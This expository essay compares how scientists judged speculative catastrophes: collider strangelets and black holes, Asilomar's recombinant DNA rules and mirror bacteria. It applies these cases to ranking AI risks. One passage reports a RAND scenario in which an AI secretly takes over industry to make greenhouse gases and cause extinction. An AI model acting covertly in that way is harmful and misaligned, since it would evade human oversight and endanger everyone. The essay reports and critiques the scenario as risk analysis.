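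A strangelet is a hypothetical small lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would collect electrons and sit harmlessly in a solid, like an atom. A negatively charged one would attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing, perhaps until it had consumed the planet.

Wilczek, Jaffe, Busza and a fourth physicist then assessed the danger in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They found that a strangelet disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough, the stable form of those lumps to be negatively charged, and the collider to be able to make them. They thought each of these conditions unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to expect either of the last two.

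They also looked for evidence in nature. Some cosmic rays, which are particles from space, strike other matter with more energy than any collider can supply. If *N* collisions of the relevant kind have already occurred in nature without a disaster, the chance of a disaster in any one collision is probably not much above 1/*N*. The chance that a collider causes a disaster in *n* collisions is then at most about *n*/*N*.

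The cosmic-ray argument works well for another fear, that a violent collision could tip empty space into a more stable state and so destroy everything. Earlier work had counted about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions whose effects would have reached us by now. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its lifetime, so the chance of it causing this disaster is at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

The argument is weaker for strangelets. Iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times at the energies of older accelerators without destroying it. But a strangelet made this way would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up when it hit another nucleus. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there might emerge almost at rest and survive.

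Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for head-on collisions in nature. These occasionally happen in space when two cosmic rays meet with nearly equal and opposite momentum. Any slow strangelets they produced would drift through interstellar gas, end up in new stars and make them explode. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae in a thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets caused explosions at half that rate. The chance of making a dangerous strangelet is therefore at most one in 10¹⁹ per collision. For a collider producing 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year for ten years, the chance of destroying the Earth is at most one in 50 million.

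Even this bound depends on assumptions. Jaffe and colleagues noted that a strangelet with a lifetime of more than about a ten-millionth of a second might survive long enough to destroy the Earth, yet decay in space before it reached a star. Dar and colleagues raised the possibility that strangelets stop growing at just under the mass of the Earth and so leave stars intact, but dismissed it because it would require nature's constants to match to about one part in 10⁴⁹. Both scenarios avoid the bound by adding a hypothesis for which there was no evidence. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that no limit is possible if one accepts arbitrarily poor assumptions about physics, and they relied mainly on theory for their case.

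The next dispute concerned the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Under some theories with extra dimensions of space, the LHC could make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed directly. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate.

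Most of the black holes would start with an electric charge. If they kept it, those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun long ago, and neither shows any harm. If they were both stable and neutral, their growth would depend on the distance below which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. Below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to matter within the life of the solar system. Above that, it might consume the Earth sooner, but cosmic rays would also have created black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars. Astronomers see such stars that are more than a billion years old, which rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case remains. The calculation assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible in the stars.

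CERN's own assessment, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), used the same work. It estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and 10³¹ in the visible universe. But this cosmic-ray argument doesn't automatically cover later colliders. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) had to redo the analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* when physicists proposed a collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

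### Kent's 120 expected deaths

Dar and colleagues called their bound "safe and stringent". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied it by the world's population, then about 6 billion:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths

He thought RHIC would clearly not have received political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Most people are also risk-averse, so they would consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives. The same multiplication gives very different results for the physicists' other bounds.

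| Bound for ten years at RHIC | Highest chance of disaster | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues, fast destruction | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, revised, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, revised, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

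These are upper limits, so the true risk could be zero, and Kent accepted that it was zero if current theory was correct. His test was whether people would still go ahead if they knew the risk was as high as the bound allowed. That test is right when the bound is the only evidence, but too strict when there are also good theoretical reasons to think the disaster impossible, provided those reasons are strong enough to justify going ahead by themselves.

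The first version of the paper by Jaffe and colleagues described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They removed this after Kent criticised it, and wrote that they would not try to say what level of risk was acceptable. According to Kent, the US government had already authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. Alvaro De Rújula, who worked on the bound of one in 50 million, called it "absurd" to multiply that figure by the world's population.

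Kent compared the bounds with British policy on radioactive waste, which at the time did not accept more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Applied consistently to 6 billion people, that policy would require the yearly chance of destroying the Earth to be below about 10⁻¹⁵. If the loss of future generations also counted, the limit would be about 10⁻²². Kent considered the objection that such limits ignore the benefits of research and might stop progress altogether, but answered that benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible. He argued that scientists and experts with no stake in an experiment should agree on acceptable limits before it takes place.

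### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A probability of 10⁻¹⁵ is much smaller than the chance that a physicist has made a mistake. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. The paper objects that this estimate is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

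Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens, and *A* that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other, with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so

P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

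P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and that an unsound argument would leave a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so calculating the first more precisely would hardly change the total.

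A one in 1,000 chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Dar and colleagues' strangelet bound takes about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to about 0.3%. Experts have also made large errors when the stakes were high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

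The RHIC argument had a flaw. If a disaster of this kind had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to notice, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected for it and still found a yearly risk below 10⁻¹², which shows that a flawed safety argument can have a true conclusion.

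The hardest term to estimate is P(*X*|not *A*), the danger that remains if the argument fails. If it is one in ten instead of one in 1,000, the total rises to about one in 10,000. If it is one in a billion, the total stays at one in a billion. Jaffe and colleagues had already pointed out that the assumptions under which the cosmic-ray bounds fail do not make RHIC any more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet. An error in the argument about stars would remove one reason for confidence but leave the theoretical reasons in place.

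Ord and colleagues reply that a very low value for this term needs a separate argument. They suppose that people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being unsound. The chance of disaster given an unsound argument would then have to be below 0.15%, and in their view nobody had justified such a figure. They praise the LHC analysis for using several arguments, each of which covers cases where the previous one fails. The formula can't supply the true probability, but it gives a safety team reason to look for an independent second argument instead of making the first estimate more precise.

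### Rules for acting without probabilities

Decision theorists distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Under uncertainty, the simplest cautious rule is maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Severity-first ranking similarly sorts capabilities by their worst outcomes. Applied without limits, maximin would have forbidden the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), since the worst outcome of running it was the end of the Earth and the worst outcome of cancelling it was some lost physics research.

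The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited the use of maximin in his 2006 paper *A Core Precautionary Principle*, building on conditions from John Rawls. The rule is reasonable only if decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic.

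For RHIC, the possible loss was clearly unacceptable, and most people outside physics could probably have done without the gain. The dispute was about the other two conditions. Someone convinced by the theoretical case against strangelets would say that the disaster was not realistic, so maximin didn't apply. The second condition, that people care little about the gain, is harder to meet for AI, because a capability that could help an attacker may also help develop medicines that people care about very much. Refusing it could then have unacceptable outcomes too, and applying maximin would mean comparing two bad worst cases.

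The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a more flexible rule in his 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. Under his catastrophic harm precautionary principle, regulators should take special measures against catastrophic worst cases even when they cannot judge the probabilities reliably. When they do have probabilities, they should consider the expected harm and can pay somewhat more than that amount to avoid a disaster, as people do when they buy insurance. They must also count the costs and dangers of the precaution itself. A separate principle for irreversible harm covers the value of waiting. Sunstein's rule is easier to defend than pure maximin because regulators can reject a ruinously expensive precaution. But they would still need severity or some other criterion to rank two catastrophes of unknown probability.

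The economist Martin Weitzman reached a more extreme result in a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change. The result concerns fat-tailed losses, whose probability falls slowly as their size grows. Suppose there is a one in 10 chance of 10 deaths, a one in 100 chance of 100, a one in 1,000 chance of 1,000, and so on. Each entry adds one expected death, so the total grows for as long as the list continues. If each tenfold increase in deaths were instead 100 times less likely, the entries would add 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the total would level off at about 1.1.

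Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the first list would end after nine lines. Weitzman's total has no such limit because he measured lost welfare and assumed that the loss grows without bound as people's consumption approaches zero. He argued that the tail stays fat because nobody has seen enough cases to rule out the extremes. The expected loss is then infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything it has today for a little more security against the worst case.

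William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and people regard a near-total loss as infinitely bad. He noted that people don't treat their own deaths that way, since they accept a small risk of dying for a modest benefit every time they drive. He also argued that society can often learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens. This last argument works well for slow climate change but is weaker for a harm that is sudden or cannot be stopped.

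Even if Weitzman is right, his theorem cannot rank technologies, because any two with infinite expected losses are tied, however different their dangers. Putting a finite value on each life makes it possible to rank them. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the death of 8 billion people is a loss of $80 quadrillion. A one in a billion chance of that is worth $80 million in precautions, and a one in a million chance is worth $80 billion. Correcting the probability for unsound arguments can therefore matter more than choosing between these rules.

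### When every technology has a catastrophic story

A strict severity-first ranking puts nearly everything in the top tier, because someone can invent a path to catastrophe for almost any technology. A better translation program, for example, could cause a misunderstanding between nuclear powers.

Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger offers an enormous reward for your wallet, and whenever you doubt him, he raises the reward until it outweighs your doubt. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends acting on low-probability warnings when the possible harm is large enough, considers whether its principle would likewise prohibit almost anything. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* similarly complains that once extinction is a possible outcome, almost any sacrifice to avoid it seems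 tolerable.

Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the expected losses cancel out. A possible catastrophe should affect a decision only if there is reason to think one option makes it more likely than the other. It shouldn't count against the translation program unless someone can explain why the program would cause more dangerous misunderstandings than it prevents.

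That is a plausibility requirement, and it excludes many stories without using any numbers. The strangelet story met it at first and deserved an investigation, because it had a mechanism and physicists could not immediately refute each step. After the investigation, it was reasonable to exclude the story because two of the four requirements had no support and evidence from space also counted against it.

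Applying the requirement still takes some judgment of likelihood. Suppose two stories each have five independent steps. If each step in the first has a 50% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. If each step in the second has a 1% chance, that falls to one in 10 billion. A regulator who asks only whether each step is possible would admit both. To separate them, someone has to grade the steps, at least roughly, as demonstrated, likely or conjectural.

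A fixed minimum probability, below which risks are ignored, is hard to apply. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that 10⁻¹⁰ might be a reasonable cutoff and says that one in 1,000 is far too large to dismiss. But *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that people who can reason fairly well about one in 10,000 mostly confuse themselves at one in a billion. The safety argument could also be wrong, and if its possible errors leave a one in a million chance of disaster, nobody can show that the total probability is below 10⁻¹⁰.

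A higher minimum probability can also exclude harms with more expected deaths than some it includes. If regulators ignored anything less likely than one in a million, they would exclude a one in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people (800 expected deaths) but include a one in 100 chance of killing 2,000 (20 expected deaths). They could correct this by lowering the minimum as the harm grows, for example by including any harm with at least one expected death. They would then be using expected harm to choose what goes on the list, and severity only to order it.

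Requiring a plausible mechanism for each harm avoids most of this arithmetic and suits cases where numbers would be guesses. Likelihood still matters, but it enters as a judgement about evidence instead of a probability. Specialists can debate that judgement one step of the mechanism at a time, though whoever decides that a step is plausible has considerable power.

### The same dispute over AI

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) contrasts this with a project whose AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Earlier surveys disagree just as widely. *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance that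 AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, and a group of 89 forecasters and other experts who gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by the end of this century.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on any of the current estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, because there are no comparable past cases and no theory from which to calculate it. Astronomers, by contrast, can at least calculate the path of an asteroid. The essay adds that when a government restricts people's freedom, for instance by stopping companies from releasing open models, it owes them a justification they could reasonably accept.

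This is a strong argument against treating 10% as a measurement, but it gives little reason to treat the risk as small, because a probability that nobody can estimate may be high or low. The bounds on collider risk were low because cosmic rays had caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. AI developers have no comparable natural evidence.

In a 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, two long-standing critics of environmental alarm argue that examining "the actual pathways to catastrophic outcomes" and the assumptions behind them would be more useful than a better probability estimate. One of their examples is a 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but found it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The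 critics ask why an AI able to take over that much industry in secret could not also make more warheads.

The essay accepts that people could do terrible damage with AI, and says that a nuclear holocaust would be unthinkable even if some people survived. But it argues that the debate concentrates on extinction and neglects more plausible disasters. Most of this is compatible with a moderate severity-first ranking, which would not yet count a purely speculative path to extinction and so would put a well-supported path to a hundred million deaths above it.

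*Big Bang, Low Bar* predates the essay but answers the general demand for firmer evidence. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. When a choice cannot wait, and doing nothing is also an option, decision-makers have to work with rough expert judgements. The paper also argues that AI is not a case of Pascal's mugging, because the probabilities people claim for disaster are far from tiny. Even a 0.38% chance of killing 8 billion people comes to about 30 million expected deaths, compared with 120 at the RHIC bound.

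The comparison with the shuttle is partly fair, but the Challenger engineers could point to a specific part, a rubber seal that stiffened in the cold. A high claimed probability can't replace a mechanism, since Pascal's mugger could also claim 10%. Alexander gives part of a mechanism in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, where he argues that each generation of models has been more intelligent than the last and that at some point they will exceed human intelligence. This supports the first step of a path to catastrophe, but it does not establish the later ones, such as that the system would act against people and that they could not stop it.

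Both sides could also learn from the American atomic bomb project, whose scientists worried in 1942 that an explosion might set off a nuclear reaction throughout the atmosphere. Homeland Security News Wire presents their investigation as a model of discipline for people who make alarming claims about AI. The scientists' calculations showed that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said years later that he would have stopped the work if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could find no such estimate in the scientists' report, and the physicist Hans Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up. The analysis of the mechanism, rather than a probability estimate, justified the test. The people who wanted to build the bomb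 did that analysis before they tested it, whereas the demand for extraordinary evidence about AI falls mainly on those who want developers to slow down.

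## Recombinant DNA and mirror life as judgements made in advance

Biologists have twice had to judge a possible catastrophe with much less evidence than physicists had about colliders, where fears could be tested against billions of years of cosmic rays. In the 1970s, biologists graded recombinant DNA experiments, which join DNA from different species, by how dangerous the results might be. Within a few years, many of them considered the grades too strict. In 2024, a group of scientists warned that bacteria made of mirror-image molecules could kill people, animals and plants on a vast scale, although nobody could make such bacteria at the time.

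### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists assemble from different sources, for example by putting a frog gene into the DNA of a bacterium. The bacterium then copies the foreign gene whenever it divides. Recombinant DNA became much easier to make in 1972, when researchers found that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA in a way that leaves ends that stick to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Most laboratories used the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut.

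The first alarm about recombinant DNA concerned an experiment that the biochemist Paul Berg planned in 1971. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during the later dispute, Berg intended to join bacterial genes to SV40 and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another scientist phoned Berg to object because *E. coli* grows in people's intestines, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and by 1973 the available data showed no sign of a change in their cancer rates. But nobody knew what the virus's genes would do inside a gut bacterium.

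In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The group reasoned that *E. coli* exchanges genes with disease-causing bacteria, so the new DNA might spread through human, animal or plant populations. They acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and did not estimate how many people might fall ill. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that all of them observed the pause.

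### Asilomar's four levels

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

| Level | What the experiment might produce | Some of the precautions | Example |
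|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes |
| Low | A new organism, but probably no more harmful or harder to treat | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | An organism with significant potential to cause disease or disrupt ecosystems | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria | DNA from mammals and birds |
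| High | An organism whose effects could be severe | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of all waste | Giving more antibiotic resistance to a very virulent human pathogen |

A few experiments were to wait until better containment existed. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that might make a harmful product.

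The levels came close to a severity-first ranking. Berg and colleagues wrote that accurate risk estimates were difficult because of "our ignorance of the probability that the anticipated dangers will manifest themselves", so the scientists graded experiments largely by what could go wrong. They still used rough clues about likelihood, such as putting mammalian DNA above fish DNA because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Whether doctors could treat an infection also affected the level, as it did in the pathogen risk groups.

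The scientists also proposed making the feared harm less irreversible by using bacteria and viruses too weak to multiply outside a laboratory. They expected this to make some experiments many orders of magnitude safer. If one of these bacteria escaped, it might still harm the person who swallowed it, but it would be very unlikely to start an epidemic.

Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter. An NIH committee then spent most of a year turning the statement into detailed rules. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson describes the committee as finally "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". The NIH issued the rules in June 1976. They bound only scientists funded by the NIH, although other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply.

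### The mouse experiments

To test the main fear, a team at the NIH that included Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of polyoma virus, which can give rodents tumours, into weakened *E. coli*. Polyoma infects mice very easily, so if it could not get from a bacterium into a mouse, other viruses would probably have trouble doing so too. In 1979 the team reported that mice did not become infected when they swallowed the bacteria or were injected with them.

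A companion study helps to explain why. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, gave animals the viral DNA without its protein coat. When injected into mice, the DNA was roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times less infectious than the complete virus. Injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less was typically enough to infect a mouse, but mice that ate whole micrograms stayed healthy. A virus's DNA therefore seemed far less dangerous inside a laboratory bacterium than in the natural virus.

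The experiments tested one virus in one species of bacterium, so they could not show that every recombinant organism was safe. An opinion column in Grist reports the historian Susan Wright's charge that the scientists had planned the tests partly to reassure the public. It quotes one scientist as calling the choice of experiment "molecular politics, not molecular biology", and says that the weakened bacteria caused tumours in some animals but that no major journal published this. The charge of suppression looks too strong, because the team published tumour tests in hamsters in *Science* later in 1979. But the quotation is a good reason not to rest the whole case for safety on the mouse results.

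### What the first grading got wrong

The people who wrote the rules knew a lot about genes but too little about epidemics. Fredrickson thought they should have brought in infection specialists, who understood how unlikely *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, was to become an epidemic pathogen. K-12 had grown in laboratories since the 1920s and was poorly suited to life in the gut. To cause an epidemic, it would have to survive there, spread to other people and make them ill, and one foreign gene was unlikely to give it all these abilities.

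Some of this evidence was available at Asilomar. Two British scientists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experiments indicating that K-12 was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria. Anderson also asked the members of one working group how many of them had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. Fredrickson says that the group's report did consider how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but that the debate moved too fast for people to think about it properly. Specialists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 stopped treating this danger as serious, nearly two years before the mouse results were published. Inviting different people to Asilomar may therefore have helped more than new experiments would have.

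The first major relaxation of the NIH guidelines took effect in January 1979. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the steps that followed. The NIH lowered containment requirements for many K-12 experiments in January 1980, lowered them for further experiments that November, and exempted work with K-12 altogether in July 1981. About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used that strain. The NIH considered making the remaining rules voluntary in 1982 but kept them mandatory for institutions it funded.

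The rules mainly caused delay and expense. Secure laboratories were scarce, so many scientists had to ask their universities for new ones. Fredrickson says the rules clearly needed revision within six months, but they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years because the NIH had included no procedure for changing them. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, but none became law. In May 1977 opponents sued to stop the polyoma experiment, which was designed to find out whether fears about the research were justified. A court rejected the suit in March 1978.

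Even so, the scientists at Asilomar were right to treat their grades as provisional. They wrote that protection should be stricter at the beginning and that the hazards might prove less serious or less probable than they suspected. The 1978 revision finally gave the NIH a regular procedure for making changes, which required it to publish each proposal at least 30 days before an open committee meeting. Major changes then came almost every year. Any AI list that ranks capabilities before there is much evidence about them would need a similar procedure for lowering ranks as well as raising them.

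### How mirror bacteria could escape their enemies

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses only one form of most of them. Natural DNA is right-handed, while the amino acids in proteins are left-handed (Stanford University, 2024). A mirror bacterium would have left-handed DNA, right-handed amino acids and the opposite form of every other molecule that has a handedness.

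By itself, such a bacterium would grow as fast as an ordinary one on nutrients that have no handedness, according to a technical report by the scientists who raised the alarm, quoted by IFLScience. The difference would appear when it met ordinary life. Katarzyna Adamala, one of the scientists, compares molecules to hands and gloves in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. A protein of the wrong handedness does not fit the receptor that normally recognises it, just as a left glove does not fit a right hand.

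An immune system relies on such fits at several stages. Some immune cells have receptors that recognise common parts of bacteria, and these cells alert the rest of the immune system. Others swallow a bacterium, cut its proteins into pieces with enzymes and show the pieces to further cells, which help the body make antibodies. Mirror proteins would not fit many of the receptors, and the enzymes could hardly cut them. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* notes that drug researchers already use this resistance, because a mirror molecule lasts longer in the body than a natural one. The same property in a whole bacterium could let an infection grow while the body barely responded.

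Viruses and predators help keep ordinary bacteria in check by killing huge numbers of them every day, but they would have similar trouble with mirror bacteria. A virus attaches to particular molecules on a bacterium's surface and then uses the cell's machinery to copy itself, but mirror machinery could not read its DNA. A microbe that swallowed a mirror bacterium could probably digest little of it. In the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, the biologist John Glass says a mirror organism able to live in the wild would probably be "invisible to many of the processes" that limit a species.

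### The case made in 2024

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) was published as a warning in *Science*, alongside the technical report of almost 300 pages. Its 38 authors included specialists in immunology, ecology and evolution as well as people who build synthetic cells, so the group had expertise that was scarce at Asilomar. They estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* later gave a range of 10 to 30 years and a cost of about half a billion dollars.

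The argument requires someone to build a mirror cell, which would then have to escape, find food, evade immune systems and predators, and spread to places where people could not remove it. Some of these steps have more support than others. Chemists have made mirror proteins and mirror DNA, and some ordinary bacteria grow on simple nutrients such as glycerol, which has no handedness. Laboratory experiments have shown that enzymes struggle to break down mirror molecules. Nobody has observed a whole mirror bacterium, so the claim that one would flourish in soil, seawater or an animal's blood is an extrapolation.

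The authors considered the scale of the harm and whether anyone could undo it. They warned of untreatable infections in people and of damage to many other species at once. People might partly protect themselves, for example with new drugs, but they could not treat every wild animal and plant. The technical report considers releasing mirror viruses to attack mirror bacteria. According to Hanks, writing in The Debrief, it concludes that these viruses might reduce the bacteria's numbers but would have "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms".

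The scientists who gave the warning did not claim to know how likely any of this was. IFLScience quotes one of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, as saying there was too little information for a definitive estimate of the risk. Another, the microbiologist David Relman, said in CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* that after several years the group had been unable to disprove the threat and had found no fatal flaw in its reasoning. That meets a reasonable plausibility requirement, but it doesn't prove that the bacteria would be dangerous, and most of the people looking for a flaw were also making the case for the threat.

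### Objections and later events

A mirror bacterium might starve, because most food in nature, including the glucose and amino acids that ordinary microbes eat, has a handedness that a mirror cell could not easily use. It would depend on nutrients without handedness and compete for them with microbes that have other food as well, which could greatly reduce the harm. But a bacterium with few enemies can survive even if it grows slowly, and a mirror version of a bacterium that lives on sunlight and carbon dioxide would need hardly any food of the right handedness.

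Some of the body's defences might still work against mirror bacteria. Certain small proteins kill bacteria by punching holes in their membranes, and in laboratory tests on ordinary bacteria, mirror versions of these proteins worked about as well as the natural ones. The natural proteins might therefore kill mirror bacteria too. No one knows whether they could control an infection without the rest of the immune system, and people born without one important part of that system can die of infections that others barely notice.

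A separate objection is that broad restrictions could interfere with research on mirror molecules, which may lead to useful medicines. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting this work. CSPO, a science-policy centre at Arizona State University, organised a meeting that included a session on alternative views and asked how governance could keep up "without overhyping risks or stifling beneficial work". "Confronting risks of mirror life", the paper that issued the warning, calls for a ban on research that aims to create mirror bacteria, which leaves room for making individual molecules. The hard cases lie between the two, such as a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins. It could make drugs cheaply but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

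More than a hundred scientists discussed the question at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in the summer of 2025, and further meetings were to follow in Manchester and Singapore, according to the notice *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*. Researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Think Global Health published a call to turn this restraint into lasting policy, arguing that once the technology exists it will be hard to stop someone who wants to misuse it. As of early December 2026, no laboratory is known to have made a mirror cell, and no binding international ban is known to be in force.

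The statement puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the organism. In 1974 scientists asked for a pause until someone had evaluated the hazards, and that pause lasted about seven months. A prohibition that ends only when research demonstrates safety could last for decades, especially if the decisive experiment would require a living mirror bacterium. Researchers can at least test parts of the argument safely, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, which cannot reproduce.

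### Why irreversibility counts separately from size

Waiting has value when a decision cannot be reversed and people expect to learn more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974, and Claude Henry made it independently the same year. They were writing about environmental decisions, such as whether to flood a valley for a dam. If the dam proves to be a mistake, nobody can restore the valley, but a government that waits can still build the dam later.

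Suppose that allowing an activity brings a benefit of 30, in any unit, and that there is a 10% chance it proves harmful and costs 200. Allowing it now is worth

30 − 0.1 × 200 = 10

This is better than banning it forever, which is worth zero. But suppose also that waiting a year would reduce the benefit by 5 and reveal whether the activity is harmful. There is a 90% chance of good news, in which case people go ahead and gain 25. Otherwise they cancel it and gain nothing. Waiting is therefore worth

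0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 0 = 22.5

Now suppose that people could stop the harm after it began, at a total cost of 20. The harm would still reach 200 if nobody intervened, so its worst case is the same size as before. Allowing the activity now is worth

30 − 0.1 × 20 = 28

Waiting is worth at most 23 in this case, since even after bad news it would still be better to go ahead, gain 25 and spend 20 on stopping the harm (0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 5 = 23). The difference between 28 and 23 is the 5 lost by waiting, because the information would not change anyone's decision and is therefore worth nothing.

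| | Allow now | Wait and learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can stop the harm | 10 | 22.5 |
| People can stop the harm for 20 | 28 | 23 |

A ranking that recorded only the figure of 200 would score the two activities the same, even though it makes sense to delay one and go ahead with the other. Irreversibility should have its own entry because it affects when to decide as well as how much protection to put in place.

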